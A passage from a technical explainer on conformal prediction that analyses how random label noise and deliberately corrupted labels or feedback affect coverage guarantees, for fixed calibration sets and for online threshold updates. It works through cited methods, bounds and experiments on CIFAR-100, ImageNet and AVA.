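Each of these methods lowers the threshold because it assumes that the label errors are random and have raised it. If an attacker's labels have already lowered the threshold, the correction lowers it further. Suppose an attacker flips 50 of 1000 labels in a ten-class problem and reduces coverage to 85.0%, the lowest that 50 changes can cause. A user who learns that 5% of the labels are wrong and corrects for uniform noise moves the threshold from rank 901 to about rank 858, which reduces coverage to about 81%. The certified threshold for 50 changes is higher, at rank 951.

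A noise matrix doesn't help against an attacker, who can match it. If the records normally list 5% of foxes as dogs, the attacker can relabel exactly 5% of the foxes as dogs and pick those that the model already takes for dogs. The label counts look normal, but the errors now depend on the photograph, which the correction assumes they don't, and they fall where they do the most damage. The adjusted scores of Penso and Goldberger start from the recorded score, so a forged low score stays low. In regression, the attacker can replace a response with the model's own prediction, and the deconvolution then removes noise that these points never had. The boosted method of Sesia and colleagues takes the lower of two thresholds when an attack has already lowered both. The privacy scheme relies on participants following it, and a dishonest one can send any label.

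Leaving random noise uncorrected gives some protection against an attack. In the ten-class example with 10% uniform noise, an attacker might also change 50 labels. Without a correction, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.80 at worst, and clean coverage is still 92.8%. With the correction for 10% noise, coverage can fall to about 84%, because the correction removes the excess coverage that would have offset the attack's effect.

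A user who faces both random noise and deliberate label changes can combine the two defences when the noise is uniform and ε is known. Changing one label doesn't affect the set sizes, and it changes coverage of the recorded labels by at most 1/n. So k changes can raise the estimate of clean coverage by at most k/(n(1−ε)), and adding that amount to the target, on top of Penso's allowance, keeps the guarantee. The corrections above don't include this term. With ten changes among 1000 examples and 10% noise, the term is 1.1 points. Together with the allowance at δ = 0.01, the user would aim for 97.8%, the same coverage that the noisy labels gave in the example with no correction and no attack.

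## What happens when the threshold is updated from corrupted feedback?

Some systems receive the right answer soon after each prediction. A program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, for example, gets the true figure a day later. Such a system doesn't need a fixed calibration set, because it can adjust its threshold after every case. This approach, called online conformal prediction, guarantees long-run coverage for any sequence of data, even one that drifts, as long as the system receives correct feedback on whether each prediction set missed the true answer. Over a long run, each false report adds or removes about one miss.

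### Raising the threshold after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, write it as a rule for the threshold. Let q(t) be the threshold in round t, and let e(t) be 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 if it contained it. Then

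q(t+1) = q(t) + η·(e(t) − α),

where η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a covered label lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one set in ten misses.

The proof of long-run coverage needs only bounded scores, say between 0 and B. If the threshold rises above B, the set contains every label, so it can't miss and the threshold falls. If the threshold drops below 0, the set is empty, so it misses and the threshold rises. The threshold therefore never goes more than η outside the range from 0 to B. Adding up the updates over T rounds with M misses gives

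q(T+1) − q(1) = η·(M − αT).

If the starting threshold is between 0 and B, the left side is at most B + η in size, so

|M/T − α| ≤ (B+η)/(ηT).

With B = 1, η = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, the miss rate is within 0.21 percentage points of the target, whatever the data. Gibbs and Candès adjust the miscoverage level instead of the threshold, but their proof is the same. In their tests on stock-market volatility, coverage over two-year windows varied around 90% no more than chance would produce. A version that didn't adapt failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis.

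The guarantee is only an average over time. In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out that a system could meet both this guarantee and the ordinary coverage guarantee with a suitable mix of full and empty sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with a constant step size, coverage keeps swinging between 0 and 1 even when the data are independent draws from one distribution. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, coverage converges to the target on such data.

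Bastani and colleagues also let an adversary choose each new case after seeing all the earlier ones, and their method still reaches its target coverage. But in their setting the system always learns the true label, so the result doesn't cover false reports.

### Hidden misses and false alarms

A hidden miss occurs when the prediction set excludes the true label but is reported as covering it. A false alarm occurs when the set contains the true label but is reported as missing it. Hidden misses lower the threshold and reduce coverage, while false alarms raise it and enlarge the sets.

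Suppose there are H hidden misses and F false alarms in T rounds. The system then hears of M − H + F misses, and adding up the updates gives

M/T = α + (H − F)/T + (q(T+1) − q(1))/(ηT).

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, derive this identity. The last term can now be large, because false alarms keep raising a threshold that is already above B. Each one raises it by at most η(1−α), so together they add at most (1−α)F/T to the last term, less than the F/T they subtract elsewhere. Therefore

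M/T ≤ α + H/T + (B+η)/(ηT).

If a share ρ of the reports is false, long-run miscoverage is between α − ρ and α + ρ. An attacker reaches the upper limit by hiding misses, raising no false alarms and keeping the threshold between 0 and B. Wang and colleagues give a looser bound, with an extra term for the movement of the threshold. The term is unnecessary because this movement always offsets part of the error.

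For example, suppose an attacker hides 500 misses in 10,000 rounds, with a 90% coverage target and a step size of 0.05. If the threshold starts and ends between 0 and 1, the system records between 980 and 1,020 misses. The true number is between 1,480 and 1,520, so actual coverage is about 85%, but recorded coverage is about 90%.

Misses can go unrecorded even without an attacker. Suppose a company counts a prediction as correct unless a customer complains, and half of the customers who get a wrong prediction don't complain. The threshold falls until complaints reach 10% of cases, at which point 20% of the prediction sets miss the true answer. If only one in ten of these customers complains, the rule ends up returning empty sets.

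A user who is confident that at most a share ρ of reports are false can run the rule with α − ρ in place of α. For ρ = 0.05 and a 90% target, this means aiming for 95%, so long-run coverage can't fall below 90%. As with certified thresholds, the protection makes the sets easier to inflate. False alarms in 5% of rounds are enough to keep every label in every set, compared with 10% without it.

### When reports flip at random

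Suppose each report flips with probability p, whether or not the set missed. Most sets contain the true label, so most flips are false alarms, and coverage rises. The reported miss rate settles at α when the true rate is

(α − p) / (1 − 2p).

With α = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the true miss rate is 5.6%. Once p exceeds 0.1, false alarms alone push the reported miss rate above the 10% target, so the threshold rises without limit and the sets eventually contain every label.

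Wang and colleagues observed this pattern on the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 classifier and a 90% target. As they raised p, the ordinary rule's coverage approached 100% and its sets grew toward including all 100 classes.

Their first remedy is a filter. When the threshold is above B, the set contains every label, so any reported miss must be false, and the system ignores it. When the threshold is below 0, the set is empty, so the system counts a miss whatever the report. The filter helps most after a burst of false reports. Without it, when α = 0.1, a thousand false reports of a miss in a row can leave the threshold about 900η above B. Each correct report then lowers the threshold by only 0.1η, so the sets contain every label for about 9,000 more rounds. With the filter, the threshold returns to B within about nine rounds.

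The filter doesn't correct reports that arrive while the threshold is in range. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, it made the sets much smaller, but coverage stayed noticeably above 90%.

### Correcting for the flip rate

The second remedy adds a correction to the filter. If r is 1 for a reported miss and 0 otherwise, the system replaces r with

(r − p) / (1 − 2p),

which has the same average as the true outcome. (Wang and colleagues write the correction differently, but it simplifies to this.) At p = 0.2, a reported miss counts as 1.33 misses and a reported success as −0.33.

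To estimate the flip rate p, the system uses some rounds as probes, in which it returns either every label or none. It knows in advance whether a probe's set contains the true label, so it can count how often the reported feedback is wrong. The CIFAR-100 experiment used the first 50 rounds as probes, 45 with full sets and five with empty ones. Over 10,000 trials, average coverage stayed close to 90% at every flip rate tested, and the sets were almost as small as when the system knew p exactly.

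Even if the average coverage over runs is right, a single run with 50 probes and p = 0.2 could easily be seven or eight points off, because the estimate of p has a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points. Overestimating p by five points lowers coverage to 83.3%, and underestimating it by five points raises coverage to 96.7%. Reducing the typical coverage error to one point would take about 2,800 probes. Wang and colleagues report that the spread between trials grows with p.

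The correction also assumes that misses and successes flip equally often. In the silent-customer example, half of the misses go unreported and there are no false alarms, so the 45 full-set probes would show no flips and the estimate of p would be about 6%. The correction would lower the threshold further, and coverage would fall from 80% to about 71%. A user can avoid this by estimating two rates, a for false alarms among covered cases and h for hidden misses among missed ones, and replacing r with (r − a)/(1 − a − h). Five empty sets are too few to estimate h well.

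Wang and colleagues also study flips that come in runs, as when a sensor sticks. They divide time into blocks of length Δ, probe once at the start of each block, and assume that the other reports in the block match the first in being true or false. If at most f rounds in any block differ from the first, the long-run error is at most f/Δ. With blocks of 20 rounds and f = 2, the bound is 10 percentage points. The paper describes f as the number of switches between true and false reports, but its formula counts the rounds that differ from the first. These counts can differ greatly because a single switch just after the probe makes all the remaining rounds in the block differ from the first.

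They tested this version on AVA, a collection of photographs with average ratings for attractiveness, using 15,557 images for online calibration. Half of all reports were false, and in the main test the false spells lasted 200 rounds on average. If the false reports had been independent from round to round, reports that were wrong half the time would have carried no information. With frequent probes, coverage stayed close to 90%. Probing somewhat less often shortened the intervals, because fewer rounds went to probes, but with very long gaps between probes the estimates went out of date and the intervals grew again.

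Both experiments used random corruption. An attacker could do better by reporting truthfully on probes, which are easy to recognise because the set has 100 classes, and hiding misses in other rounds.

### Updating from noisy labels

Many online systems receive a label instead of a report of success or failure, and a wrong label can produce either kind of false report. Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, study uniform label noise at rate ε. If u is the share of classes outside the prediction set, false alarms occur in a share εu of covered cases, and hidden misses in a share ε(1−u) of missed ones. The formula with two rates then becomes

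(r − εu) / (1 − ε).

Xi and colleagues derive the same update differently, using a loss function whose average under noisy labels equals the ordinary loss under clean labels. With ten classes, ε = 0.1 and two labels in the prediction set, the update counts a reported miss as 1.02 misses and a reported success as −0.09 misses.

They prove that the uncorrected rule has the same excess coverage as a fixed calibration set with noisy labels, up to terms that vanish over time. The table gives their results with a ResNet-18 classifier, a 90% target, a shrinking step size and a score of one minus the model's probability.

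| Dataset (classes) | Noise rate ε | Coverage, no correction | Set size, no correction | Set size, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 5% | 94.0% | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 10% | 96.8% | 30.1 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 15% | 97.8% | 42.7 | 8.4 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 5% | 94.3% | 87.3 | 16.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 10% | 97.0% | 284.6 | 27.8 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 15% | 98.1% | 447.9 | 38.9 |

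Corrected coverage was within half a percentage point of 90% in all six cases. The uncorrected figures also agree with the theory. In the last row, the sets cover 98.1% of the true labels and 44.8% of the random ones, which works out to 90.1% of the recorded labels. For the APS score on the same data, the same calculation gives only 84%, and the paper doesn't explain the shortfall.

The step size matters as much as the correction. With a constant step of 0.05, the corrected sets in the last row averaged 347 labels instead of 39, although coverage was still within 0.3 points of the target. The sets probably grew because most ImageNet labels have scores very close to 1, so a threshold that is slightly too high adds hundreds of them to the set.

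The guarantee is also weaker than with clean labels. For 10,000 rounds, ε = 0.1 and a constant step of 0.05, the proven limit on the error is about 7.5 points with 99% confidence, compared with 0.21 points for clean labels. Xi and colleagues assume the noise rate is known, though they try an estimated rate in an appendix. As with fixed calibration sets, the correction makes an attack worse.

### One false report or one altered calibration point

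An altered point in a fixed calibration set affects every later prediction. With 1000 calibration examples, each altered point can lower coverage by about 0.1 percentage points, causing about 100 extra misses over 100,000 predictions. A hidden miss in an online system adds about one extra miss. The table compares the two cases over the same number of predictions with a 90% target.

| | Fixed set of 1000 examples | Online updates |
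|---|---|---|
| Extra misses from ten well-chosen corruptions | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Corruptions needed to hold coverage at 85% | 50 | about 5,000 |
| Corruptions needed to keep every label in every set | 100 | about 10,000 |

Corrupting 5% of the data lowers coverage by at most about five points, whether the data is a fixed calibration set or online feedback. An attacker needs access to a calibration set only once, and the damage lasts until somebody recalibrates. An attacker targeting an online system has to keep sending false reports, because the threshold recovers when they stop.

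Online systems are more exposed to short attacks. With a step size of 0.05, five false alarms in a row raise the threshold from 0.80 to above 1, so the next set contains every label. An attacker who hides every miss lowers the threshold by 0.005 per round, from 0.80 to 0.50 in 60 rounds. Average coverage over 100,000 rounds would barely change, but the sets could be far too small when the attacker wants them to fail. A shrinking step size limits such attacks late in a run. With η = t^(−0.6), the rate in the experiments by Xi and colleagues, five false alarms after 10,000 rounds raise the threshold by only about 0.02. Smaller steps also make the system slower to adapt to real changes in the data.
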